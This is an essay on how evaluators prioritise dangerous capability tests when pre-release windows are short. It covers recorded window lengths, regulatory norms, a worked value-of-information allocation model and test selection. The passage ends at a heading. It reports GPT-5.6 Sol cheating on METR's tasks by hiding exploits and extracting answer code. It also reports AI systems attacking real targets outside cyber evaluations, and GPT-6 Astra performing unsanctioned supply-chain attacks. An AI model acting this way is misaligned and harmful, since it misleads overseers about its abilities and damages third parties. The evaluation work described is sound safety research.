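# How to prioritise dangerous capability evaluations when the testing window is short

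## What evaluators must do before a release, and how long they get

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would enable severe harm, such as a serious cyberattack or the making of a biological weapon. It measures what the model can do, regardless of how it usually behaves. A model that refuses to write attack code may still be able to write it, and anyone who gets round the refusal can use that ability.

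Evaluators build each test around a threat model, a specific account of how a capability would lead to harm, covering who acts, how the model helps them, and what happens as a result. For example, a small criminal group with no expert hackers might use the model to break into a hospital's network and lock its records. The evaluator works out which part of the attack the model would have to supply, and tests whether it can.

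Most of this work falls in the weeks before a model's release. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that if outsiders can only test the commercial product, its guardrails may hide what the model can do, and harm may come before anyone finds the capability. The testing window is the period between an evaluator's first working access to the model and the date results are due. For outside evaluators since 2024, most publicly recorded windows have run from three working days to three weeks.

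### Who runs the tests, and what depends on them

Developers do most of the testing themselves. They compare the results with capability thresholds, the levels of a capability at which a developer or government has said it will require stronger safeguards or a halt. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for help with known weapons (CB-1) and one for help with novel weapons (CB-2). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 places the model at CB-1 and below CB-2, and the company therefore released it with the same expanded biological safeguards as two earlier models.

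The main government testers are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which grew out of the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI). The British and American institutes have worked together, for instance on a joint pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's o1 model (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

A third group is independent organisations, most with a speciality. METR measures how well models handle long tasks on their own, Apollo Research looks for deceptive behaviour, and SecureBio tests models' knowledge of biology. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and the firm Frontier Design as outside evaluators of that model. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though developers give it access and free use of their models. Of the fifteen evaluation reports listed in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*,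 twelve came from partnerships with developers. METR did the other three, on the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, without company involvement.

Outside results carry different weight in release decisions, even when they come from the same evaluator. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 cites external testing as consistent with its finding on AI research ability, but METR (2026) stated in its summary for the same model that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) gave its own judgement that the model did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. Readers cannot tell from the phrase "externally tested" in a release announcement whether the evaluator judged the model against a threshold.

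### Where the days go

Evaluators start by getting access to the model and setting up their tests. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR two versions of the model through an API, an interface that lets programs send requests to it. One was the final checkpoint (a saved version of the model from one point in its training) and the other was a "railfree" variant. METR also got the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning text it writes before answering), a set-up guide for OpenAI's own agent software, and answers to a questionnaire. The developer has to arrange each of these items, and the evaluator has to get it working. Charnock and colleagues note that tight limits on the number of requests can also keep evaluators from collecting enough runs for a statistically meaningful result.

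Next the team checks that its tests run. Many are agentic tasks, in which the model takes many actions in a computer environment. These need a scaffold, which is software that lets the model take those actions, use tools and keep notes. A new model may format its commands in a way that an old scaffold can't parse, so it scores zero even on tasks it is capable of doing. The team can check for this by starting with a few tasks that the previous model could solve. If the new model fails them, the problem is probably in the test setup.

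The next step is elicitation, which means getting the model to show its best performance through prompts, tools, more computation or further training. Evaluators try an approach, look at where the model went wrong, change something and try again. This process has no natural stopping point, and a deadline usually ends it while results are still improving. Evaluators then settle on one set-up and use it for all the full runs. They repeat each task several times because a model's behaviour varies between attempts, and a single attempt at a long agentic task can take hours.

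Scoring requires judgement, as METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol shows. METR estimated the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one case it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. When METR counted cheating as failure, which is its usual rule, the estimate was about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. When it counted the same attempts as successes, the estimate rose above 270 hours, far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks. When it excluded those attempts, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

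The same set of runs yielded three figures that differed by more than a factor of twenty, and the choice between them depended on what the model had done. That is why evaluators read transcripts, the step-by-step records of a model's actions and reasoning. Reading them also catches the opposite error, in which a run fails because of a broken tool or a needless refusal. METR considered none of its three figures robust. Its conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. When an evaluator relies on a developer's statement without checking it, that statement is a developer assurance. Short windows tend to increase the share of a report that rests on such assurances.

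The write-up and developer review take up the last days. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text. METR had accepted the same condition for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. METR understood the GPT-5.6 Sol review as a check for confidential material and did not change its conclusions because of it, but acknowledged that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. Under Anthropic's arrangement, METR drafts a summary, Anthropic may review and edit it, and METR signs off on the version that goes into the system card. The system card comes out with the model, so the summary has to be finished before the release.

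An invented case makes the arithmetic easier to follow; all its figures are illustrative. A team has ten working days with a new model and four threat models to cover: cyberattack, biological weapons, automated AI research, and a model that escapes its developer's control. It plans its time like this:

| Stage | Working days (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Access and set-up | 1 |
| Checking that tests run | 1 |
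| Elicitation | 2 |
| Full runs | 2 |
| Scoring and reading transcripts | 2 |
| Writing up | 1 |
| Developer review | 1 |

Elicitation and full runs get four of the ten days, or one day per threat model if the team divides them evenly. The other six days are nearly fixed. If access arrives two days late and the delivery date doesn't change, the team has only two days left for elicitation and full runs, or half a day per threat model. A team following the same plan with only three working days would run out of time after one day of elicitation.

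### Windows on the public record

No official register of testing windows exists. The fullest collection is a Substack post by miclchen, *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. The compiler used Claude Opus 4.6 for the research, then spot-checked and corrected the output, and advises anyone who needs verified figures to check the original sources. Most entries reproduce a sentence from a developer's system card or an evaluator's report, so they can be traced, but they are still second-hand. Charnock and colleagues separately support the figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and METR's own summaries give the figures for the two most recent models, including Claude Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026).

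The weekday column is a conversion from the stated dates or weeks, with public holidays left in.

| Model and release | Evaluator | Window as stated | Weekdays | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, September 2024 | METR | 12 days | 9 | miclchen, from METR's report |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | 5 | miclchen, from METR's report |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, earlier checkpoint | 5 | miclchen, from the system card |
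| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most work in a single week | 5 | miclchen, from METR's report |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | Three weeks; 15 days in the system card | 15 | miclchen, from both |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | 15–17 | miclchen, from METR's report |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI and Apollo Research | Less than a week | 5 at most | Charnock and colleagues |
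| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | 9–10 | miclchen, from METR's report |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | 6 | miclchen, from the system card |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | One week | 5 | miclchen, from the system card |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | 3 | miclchen, from the system card |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One week | 5 | miclchen, from the system card |
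| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days, two checkpoints | 6 | miclchen, from the system card |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days | 10 | METR |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days | 10 | METR |

The two figures for o3 agree if the system card's fifteen days are working days, which seems the most likely reading.

METR's windows have lengthened since the first releases in the table, from about five weekdays to ten or more. The government institutes' windows for Anthropic's models stayed between three and six weekdays. Many models went through external testing for which nobody disclosed a duration, and this could bias the record in either direction. Developers have little reason to advertise a very short window, but evaluators have good reason to mention one as a caveat on their results. A stated window can also overstate the time for testing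 because, as miclchen warns, access seven days before launch does not mean seven days of evaluation.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut testing time sharply. According to The Decoder's summary, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, GPT-4 had gone through six months of tests, while testers of o3 had only days. Sources attributed this to competition with Meta, Google and xAI. They also complained that OpenAI had promised to check for misuse such as bioweapon development with specially fine-tuned versions of its models, but had done so only for older and weaker ones. Some tests, they added, used checkpoints of models that were still changing. One tester, quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, calls the shorter schedule reckless and argues that more capable models call for more caution.

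OpenAI answered that automated testing had made the work more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

The contrast between six months and a few days probably exaggerates the fall in testing time. METR worked on o3 for three weeks, so only some testers were limited to days. According to miclchen's list, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts about seven months before GPT-4's launch, but the list doesn't include how long any of them had the model. OpenAI's reply addresses only some of the criticism. Automation speeds up the running and scoring of standard tests, but it does not supply the fine-tuned versions that the sources said were missing.

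### What the norms provide

Appendix 3.4 of the EU's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted by miclchen, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, a 2025 standard that sets minimum operating conditions for external evaluations, also says at least 20 business days are often necessary for "substantially novel systems".

None of the windows in the table is known to reach that figure. METR had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5, half that number, and UK AISI had three with Claude Opus 4.6. The GPT-5 window comes closest. METR received its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and delivered preliminary results on 1 August, and the model was released on 7 August. There were 20 weekdays from 10 July to the day before release, but it is unclear whether METR still had access in the final week.

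If the invented team had twenty working days instead of ten, fixed tasks would still take six, so the time for measurement would grow from four days to fourteen, or three and a half per threat model. The real gain would be somewhat smaller, because more runs produce more transcripts to read. Charnock and colleagues write that more time lets evaluators design tests for the particular model, and debug, adapt and repeat them.

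Both norms leave developers some room. "Most" and "often" allow exceptions, and under AEF-1 a developer could argue that an incremental update is not substantially novel. This flexibility makes some sense. METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a low-risk incremental improvement on its predecessors, and two weeks may well have been enough to establish that. But evaluators run the tests partly to find out whether a model is incremental, and version numbers are a poor guide. Claude Mythos 5.2 sounds like a minor update, yet METR (2026) believed it was a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers.

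In the US, an executive order of June 2026 provides for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026). Thirty calendar days contain 20 to 22 weekdays, which is close to the European figure, but this is a maximum, whereas the EU and AEF-1 figures are minimums. The framework gives access only to the government, not to groups like METR. It is also narrower in subject matter, since *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the version that the White House completed in August as a set of cybersecurity assessments that developers may decline.

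Outsiders cannot easily establish how much time the framework gives testers in practice. CBS News reported on 10 September that the White House had still not published it. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to produce key documents about it, despite an agreement with a nonprofit after a freedom-of-information lawsuit.

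### Why windows shrink

Testing windows are most often short because the release date is fixed. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that longer evaluations take up a developer's staff time and can interfere with its release schedule. A company that expects a rival to launch is under more pressure to avoid each extra week. External testing comes last, so it loses time when training or safety work overruns. UK AISI received an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025, and Anthropic released the model on 29 September. Anthropic described the arrangements as "fairly short notice".

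Late checkpoints are a related problem. Developers keep adjusting a model until shortly before launch, so an evaluator can have an early version for longer or a near-final version for a few days. Apollo Research received one checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, ahead of a launch on 5 February, and declined to give a formal assessment. SecureBio had to fit two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 into its eight days. METR's observations of Claude Mythos 5.2, by contrast, concern an early snapshot and date from 23 September 2026, nearly seven weeks before the release on 9 November. Testing an early snapshot reduces the time pressure on the evaluator but leaves some doubt about how closely the snapshot resembles the released model.

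Governments can also shorten each other's testing windows. On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers until a US review. The stated aim was to make sure US systems were secure before the models went to partners (Reuters, in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026). A blunter reason, "Because they're American companies", is quoted in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

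When evaluators test in sequence and the release date is fixed, each day the first spends on its review leaves the second with one day less. An institute that had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 has very little time to lose. The US administration had reversed its request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), and American developers could again give UK AISI early access without going against Washington's wishes.

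## Deciding which threats to test first

Developers test a model before release because the results may change what they do. The invented team's plan gave each of its four threat models an equal share of the time, which is simple but ignores this purpose. A test protects people only if a bad result would lead the developer to add safeguards or hold the model back. An evaluator can estimate how much a test is worth before the window opens, and decision theorists call this quantity the value of information.

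### What a day of testing is worth

The estimate needs three inputs for each threat model. One is the prior probability, p, that the model has crossed the capability threshold, judged before any testing. Another is the loss averted, L, meaning the harm people are spared because the evaluator finds the capability before release and not after it. The last is how quickly testing finds a capability that is there. A convenient way to write this is the detection curve

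s(t) = 1 − exp(−kt)

where s(t) is the detection probability after t days and k sets how fast it rises. With k = 0.35, the detection probability is about 30% after one day, 50% after two and 83% after five. Each day catches the same fraction of what the earlier days missed, so returns diminish.

The expected value of spending t days on a threat is p·L·s(t), where p is the chance that there is something to find, L is the harm averted by finding it, and s(t) is the chance of finding it in that time. The marginal value of more time is the derivative, p·L·k·exp(−kt). The team should give each hour to the threat with the highest marginal value, which falls as that threat gets more time, and switch when another threat's is higher. At the best split, every threat that gets any time has the same marginal value, λ, and receives ln(pLk/λ)/k days. Threats whose marginal value starts below λ get no time.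 Search teams have used similar reasoning to find wrecks such as the submarine USS Scorpion, combining the probability that the wreck lay in a given area with the chance that a search there would find it.

### The ten-day case

In this version of the invented case, another evaluator has taken on the threat of a model escaping its developer's control, so the team covers persuasion instead, meaning a model that manipulates people on a large scale. All the inputs are illustrative, and L is in arbitrary units of harm. The days for each threat are days of the whole window, so they include its share of set-up, transcript reading and writing up.

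| Threat model | p | L | k | Days to reach 50% detection | Marginal value at the start | Best share of ten days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 0.30 | 40 | 0.35 | 2.0 | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| Biological weapons | 0.10 | 100 | 0.20 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| Automated AI research | 0.10 | 60 | 0.15 | 4.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Persuasion | 0.20 | 5 | 0.50 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0 |

(Rounding loses the last tenth of a day.)

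The calculation gives time first to cyber, where extra time is worth most. After 2.1 days, cyber's marginal value has fallen to 2.0, the same as biology's, and the two share the time from there. Once they have used 8.4 days in total, the marginal value of each has fallen to 0.9, and AI research starts to get time too. At the end of the ten days, all three have a marginal value of about 0.81. Persuasion starts at 0.5, so it would get time only if the window were longer than about 17 days. These steps only determine the total time for each area, and the team can run the tests in parallel.

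AI research gets little time because it is slow to test. Its expected loss, p·L, is half that of cyber, but it gets less than a sixth as much time. Its 0.7 of a day might not be enough to get a long agentic task running. The curve treats the first hour as the most productive, whereas a real test yields nothing until it works. Rounding the best split to five days each for cyber and biology only reduces the expected loss averted from 16.3 units to 16.2.

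The plan should also change as results come in. The chance that the team finds a dangerous cyber capability within its 4.7 days is about 24% (0.30 × 0.81). If that happens on the second day, the team has answered the threshold question and can spend the remaining cyber days on other tests.

### When the inputs are wrong

The next table changes one input at a time and works out the best split again.

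| Change | Cyber | Biology | AI research | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7 | 4.5 | 0.7 | 0 |
| p for cyber is 0.15 | 3.1 | 5.2 | 1.6 | 0 |
| L for biology is 200 | 3.7 | 6.3 | 0 | 0 |
| p for AI research is 0.30 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 4.7 | 0 |
| L for persuasion is 50 | 3.9 | 3.1 | 0 | 3.1 |
| Window of 3 days | 2.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Window of 20 days | 6.6 | 7.9 | 5.2 | 0.4 |

For a given k, only the product of p and L matters, so a factor-of-two error in the probability has the same effect as one in the harm. Doubling the product adds 0.69/k days to a threat's share, before the shares are adjusted to fit the window, which reduces the gain. That comes to 2 days for cyber and 4.6 for AI research, so errors change the plan most for threats that are slow to test. In every ten-day row, cyber gets at least three days and biology at least two. The team could commit those five days in advance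 and hold the other five until it has some early results.

A recent case suggests that evaluators can easily set p too low for AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR formed this view using a private version of the risk report and extensive non-public data, which a team with ten days of API access would not have.

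The same review shows why p and L must refer to the same threshold. Developers set an early-warning threshold below the level at which serious harm becomes likely, so a model can have a high chance of having crossed it while L is fairly low. A team that estimates p for the early-warning threshold but L for the catastrophe will overstate the value of the test.

L is the hardest input to defend. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that capability assessments focus on what a model can do and do not directly measure the risk it poses, and that there is little guidance on how to use their results in a broader risk model. An evaluator who writes "40" for cyber is recording a judgement. Writing it down still helps, because a colleague can then dispute it and check whether a different number would change the plan.

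The detection curve can also fail, because it assumes that enough days of testing would eventually find any capability. In June 2026, METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities (METR, 2026). The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR could not establish the bound. METR concluded that it would need more hard tasks ready to use. More days with the same 38 tasks would have added little.

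### Thresholds an earlier model has already crossed

Often, p is highest for threats where the previous model has already crossed the threshold. A new test would very probably find the capability, but L has fallen to zero because the developer already applies the safeguards that the threshold calls for. A team that looks only at p could misapply the formula and test these threats first. It is now more useful to test whether the model has reached the next threshold and whether the safeguards work.

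Anthropic's treatment of chemical and biological weapons follows this pattern. Anthropic had already placed Claude Opus 5 at CB-1 (known weapons). It judged that the model posed no more risk in this area than Claude Mythos 5, and kept the protections it had used for Claude Opus 4.8. The open question for Claude Opus 5.5 was therefore CB-2 (novel weapons). Anthropic compared Opus 5.5 with Claude Mythos 5.1, which had shown weaknesses it considered disqualifying for CB-2. The two models' test results differed only modestly, and Opus 5.5 had not improved on several of those weaknesses, which limit its ability to substitute for scarce human experts.

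An outside team with a few days for biology could test for those weaknesses first. If a new model no longer had them, the CB-2 judgement would be in doubt, and that could change the release. Another run of questions about known weapons would probably not affect the judgement or the release.

Evaluators also need to check that they are using the current threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes changes to the company's thresholds for automated AI research and novel weapons, so a value of p carried over from an earlier model may be based on an outdated definition.

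Safeguard tests can lead a developer to tighten or loosen its safeguards. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still barring dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. A company making such a change needs to know whether dangerous requests now get through. For Opus 5.5's cyber safeguards, Anthropic temporarily chose a wider margin against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's restrictions) and accepted more false positives while it worked on reducing them. Because L counts only harm averted, the formula leaves out the benefit of a test that lets a developer safely stop blocking legitimate work. A fuller version would include it.

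### Releases that cannot be undone

L depends on what the developer can still do after release. If the model runs on the developer's own servers and a problem is found in the second week, the developer can tighten a filter or withdraw the model. Finding the problem before release would then have prevented only the harm done before that fix. If the developer has published the model's weights, anyone with a copy can run the model and nobody can recall the copies, so L covers harm for as long as people use them.

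An open release may raise L for every threat. If it multiplies every L by the same factor, the best split of days stays the same, but each extra day becomes more valuable, which strengthens the case for a longer window. The split changes only when some harms are easier to undo than others. For example, a team might double L for biology and give it 6.3 of the ten days, partly because nobody can recall a spreading pathogen the way companies can patch a software flaw that attackers are exploiting. Anthropic similarly separates reversible from irreversible threats when it assesses the risk from misaligned models, and argues for its mitigations against each separately.

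### Threats that other evaluators are testing

If another group has a chance c of finding the same capability before release, the team's own test matters only when that group misses it, so the test's value is multiplied by 1 − c. Suppose, again for illustration, that a specialist biology group would catch the capability 60% of the time. The team's best allocation for biology then drops from 4.5 days to 1.5, while cyber rises to 5.6 and AI research to 2.8.

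This assumes the two groups' misses are unrelated. Groups that use the same questions and scaffold tend to miss the same things, so a second test of that kind adds even less than the formula implies. If the team wants to test a threat that others cover, it should use a different method.

The team also has to know who else is testing, and confidentiality terms may hide this. It can at least ask the developer before access begins. It should be more careful about counting the developer's own tests in c, because an outside evaluator is there partly to avoid relying on those tests.

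### Threats nobody has listed

The formula can only rank threats that someone has thought of. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists this among the known limits of benchmarks and evaluations, which fail to capture risks from using AI in new domains and for novel tasks. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions when users asked in Morse code, which people discovered only after its release. Anthropic's risk report treats "Threat modeling is sufficient" as a claim that needs its own argument, and evaluators could usefully do the same for their own lists of threats.

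Incidents are one reason to add a threat to the list. In several cases during 2026, AI systems told only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation attacked real targets outside it. Some of these were supply-chain attacks, which reach a victim by compromising software that it depends on. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes how the institute tested for this behaviour before that model's release, using fully simulated scenarios. GPT-6 Astra carried out such attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. The test concerned what the model tends to do as well as what it can do, so a team that had fixed its list of capability tests a year earlier would probably not have included it. Anthropic also responded to incidents by raising its assessment of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after disclosures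 about model behaviour in cyber evaluations.

A team can reserve some time for open-ended probing, in which experts look for surprises without a fixed task list. In the ten-day case, reserving one day lowers the expected loss averted on the listed threats from 16.3 to 15.5, or about 5%. That reduction seems worth accepting, although nobody can calculate what the experts will find.

### The proportionality test

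The formula divides a testing window of fixed length, but regulators must first determine how much testing they may demand. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, approach this question through proportionality, a principle of EU law. Since August 2025 the EU AI Act has required providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate systemic risks, and under this principle any such measure must be suitable, necessary and balanced.

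A suitable evaluation must give some minimum amount of information about the risk. Mougan and colleagues propose four criteria. The test should be realistic, with the noise and incomplete information found in real conditions. It should be sensitive enough to detect changes in performance, which rules out tests that are far too easy or far too hard. It should also be specific to the risk and rigorous as a measurement. How well a test must meet each criterion depends on the case.

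An evaluation is necessary, at a given level of effectiveness, if no other evaluation is at least as effective and less burdensome. Burden includes the cost of developing and running the test and how far it intrudes on the provider's business, such as by requiring access to sensitive parts of the model. This step may rule out fewer evaluations than expected. In the paper's case study, on finding and exploiting unknown software flaws, all three test methods considered include versions that count as necessary, ranging from a cheap exercise with strong hints to an expensive and realistic one.

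The next step is balancing, in which the evaluator or regulator weighs the information from an evaluation against its burden. They consider the model's estimated risk and the confidence in that estimate. If no estimate exists, early signs such as the training data or an open-source release can guide the choice. They also consider the provider's size, its release strategy and "the extent to which constraints are self-inflicted".

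That last phrase matters when the window is short, because a launch date is arguably a self-inflicted constraint. A developer that schedules its release ten days after the final checkpoint has itself made a three-week test burdensome, and on this reasoning it should not be able to cite the delay as grounds for testing less. A rival's launch is a weak justification for a large company that could have started external testing earlier. It is a somewhat better one for a small company, since the framework weighs burden relative to a provider's capacity.

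The formula and the legal test fit together. A team can use suitability to discard poor tests before it divides any time, and p·L·s(t) is one way to quantify the benefit side of the balance. The marginal value at the end of the window helps show whether the window is long enough. In the ten-day case, an eleventh day would avert about 0.8 units of expected loss, so the window is too short if a day's delay harms society less than that. Mougan and colleagues add that the EU's precautionary principle gives considerable weight to continuing until there is adequate confidence in the risk estimate, a standard an evaluator does not meet by stopping because the days have run out.

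The paper does not provide the numbers. It says that determining how much information an evaluation provides, and weighing that against the evaluation's burden, is an open challenge, and it leaves the final choice to "scientifically grounded normative judgment". Several of its authors work at the EU's AI Office, but the European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026) states that the paper does not represent the office's views or commit it to anything.

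### Ranking by severity, or testing everything

A team that distrusts its estimates of p can instead rank threats by severity alone, or give every threat the same coverage each time.

People agree more readily on how severe a threat is than on how likely it is. Two experts who disagree about whether a model is near a threshold may both accept that a pandemic is worse than a data breach. Ranking by severity also guards against dismissing a catastrophe because somebody guessed a low probability. The team can settle the ranking months before it sees the model, so reassuring benchmark scores from the developer cannot change the ranking.

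The best argument for fixed coverage is that it makes results comparable from one model to the next. A team that skips the AI research tests for three releases has no trend to use when it next estimates p. Giving each threat equal time also means the team doesn't have to defend leaving one out. In a very short window, though, equal shares may be useless, because three days split across four threats is three-quarters of a day each, and set-up could take most of that.

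The table compares these rules in the ten-day case. The last column shows the results if the true p for AI research was 0.30 instead of the 0.10 the team had assumed, with each rule's days unchanged.

| Rule | Cyber | Biology | AI research | Persuasion | Expected loss averted | If p for AI research is 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 4.7 | 4.5 | 0.7 | 0 | 16.3 | 17.6 |
| Days in proportion to severity | 2.0 | 4.9 | 2.9 | 0.2 | 14.4 | 18.7 |
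| Equal days | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 13.5 | 17.3 |
| Everything on the most severe threat | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Formula, with two days kept for AI research | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 16.1 | 19.2 |

The formula does best when its estimates are right. With one bad estimate it does worse than allocating days by severity, and if p for AI research were above about 0.32 it would also do worse than splitting the days equally. Testing only the worst threat does badly in both columns, because the later days on biology find so little. The last row seems the best choice for most teams. Keeping two days for a severe threat that is slow to test lowers the result by about 1% if the estimates are right and raises it by about 9% with the one bad estimate.

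### How METR and the government institutes choose

METR decides its scope mainly by specialising. According to its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), the core goal of its risk assessment work is to establish whether the AI industry as a whole poses significant near-term risk from loss of control. Its recent agreements with Anthropic are narrower and cover AI research ability. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR asked whether using the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the model was in development. It did not assess the model's alignment.

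When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it similarly concentrated on capability because it considered this the more important limit on catastrophic loss of control for current models, but it expects alignment to matter more as models improve. METR's reasoning is close to a value-of-information argument. If a model is too weak to cause the catastrophe whatever its aims, learning more about its aims is unlikely to change the decision.

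METR's focus on AI research can make sense even though that threat came third in the invented case, because METR has suitable tasks ready and gets information that most teams lack. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR relied mainly on material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and a staff interview, and used its own tests as a supplement. A specialist like this has a higher k. Raising k for AI research from 0.15 to 0.35 increases its share of the ten days from 0.7 to 2.2, and the share rises further if few others are testing the same threat. METR says it also conducts evaluations partly to pilot arrangements for third-party testing, a benefit that a formula built around a single decision leaves out.

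The UK institute has a broader remit. Called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, it initially planned to focus pre-deployment testing where it could add most value. UK AISI's *Our Research Agenda* is more specific, prioritising risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, risks that the most advanced AI especially worsens, and work that a government-backed body is best placed to do. Severity corresponds to L, and the last factor resembles the discount for other evaluators' work. The listed factors do not include speed of testing, which matters more in a three-day window than in a research programme.

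These priorities lead to six domains: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. The institute expects the list to change as it looks for new risks. It is unlikely to cover all six in a few days, and its published work on the newest OpenAI models is much narrower. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers only whether the models can find their own way into a simulated company network with no deliberately planted weakness. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test.

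It is harder to establish from outside why the US centre chose the threats it did. The White House's voluntary framework consists of cybersecurity assessments, which has influenced the choice. Cyber also comes first in the invented case, so the choice may well be sound. But while the framework is unpublished, outsiders can't tell whether officials compared cyber with biology or AI research before choosing it.

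## Choosing the tests within one threat model

After dividing its days between threats, a team has to choose which tests to run for each. The invented team gives cyber four of its ten days under the plan that keeps two days for AI research. Those four days include set-up, scoring and writing up, so only 1.6 days go to measuring the model, split equally between elicitation and full runs. Few teams could run all their cyber tests in that time. A team can save time by picking tests of the right difficulty and running fewer items from each.

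### Very easy tests and very hard ones

A screening test is a quick test that a team uses to decide whether it needs a slower and more expensive one. If the model can't do a step that an attack requires, it can't carry out the attack. For example, the criminal group that wants to lock a hospital's records has no expert hackers, so the model would have to get them into the network. If it can't break into a single machine with a well-known flaw, even with a hint about where to look, it won't get through a defended hospital network, and the team can skip the expensive simulation.

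An easy task can only screen for a harmful one if the harmful task depends on it. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, notes that a model may excel at one capability and fail at a superficially similar one. A model that does badly on a quiz about network protocols might still attack a network by trial and error, so the quiz would be a poor screen. The model also has to fail clearly. If it solves three of twenty easy tasks, it has shown some ability, and the team should go on to the slower test.

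When the model passes the screen, the team learns only that it can't yet rule the threat out. The screen is therefore worth running only if the model is likely enough to fail it. For example, if the screen takes a fifth of a day and the full test takes one day, screening first saves time on average only if the chance of a plain failure is above 20%. For a leading model in an area where its predecessor passed the same screen, that chance is close to zero, and the team should skip the screen. Screening makes more sense for smaller models, or for threats where earlier models failed badly.

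A screen can also miss a dangerous capability. If one in ten models with the capability would fail the screen because they refuse or format a command badly, the whole evaluation is a tenth less likely to detect it, however good the slower test is.

*Best Practice*, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's July 2026 guide for outside evaluators, recommends automatically graded tests for screening, alongside periodic human review. It also warns that automation can lead evaluators to favour whatever a machine can score easily. Evaluators of frontier models should check tests for saturation, where the strongest models all score so highly that the test no longer separates them.

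A team that expects the model to pass an easy screen can run the hardest tasks first. If the model fails them all, the team has an upper bound on the model's ability without running anything easier. The bound rules out a threat only if carrying it out is at least as hard as the tasks, since a model that can't break into a military network may still be able to break into a hospital's.

If the model solves some of the hardest tasks, the team knows that the model is at least that capable, but not how much more it can do. This is a worse position than when the model passes a screen, because the team can usually follow a screen with a harder test, but would have to build new tasks once it has used up its hardest ones.

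### Upper bounds and stated claims in METR's work

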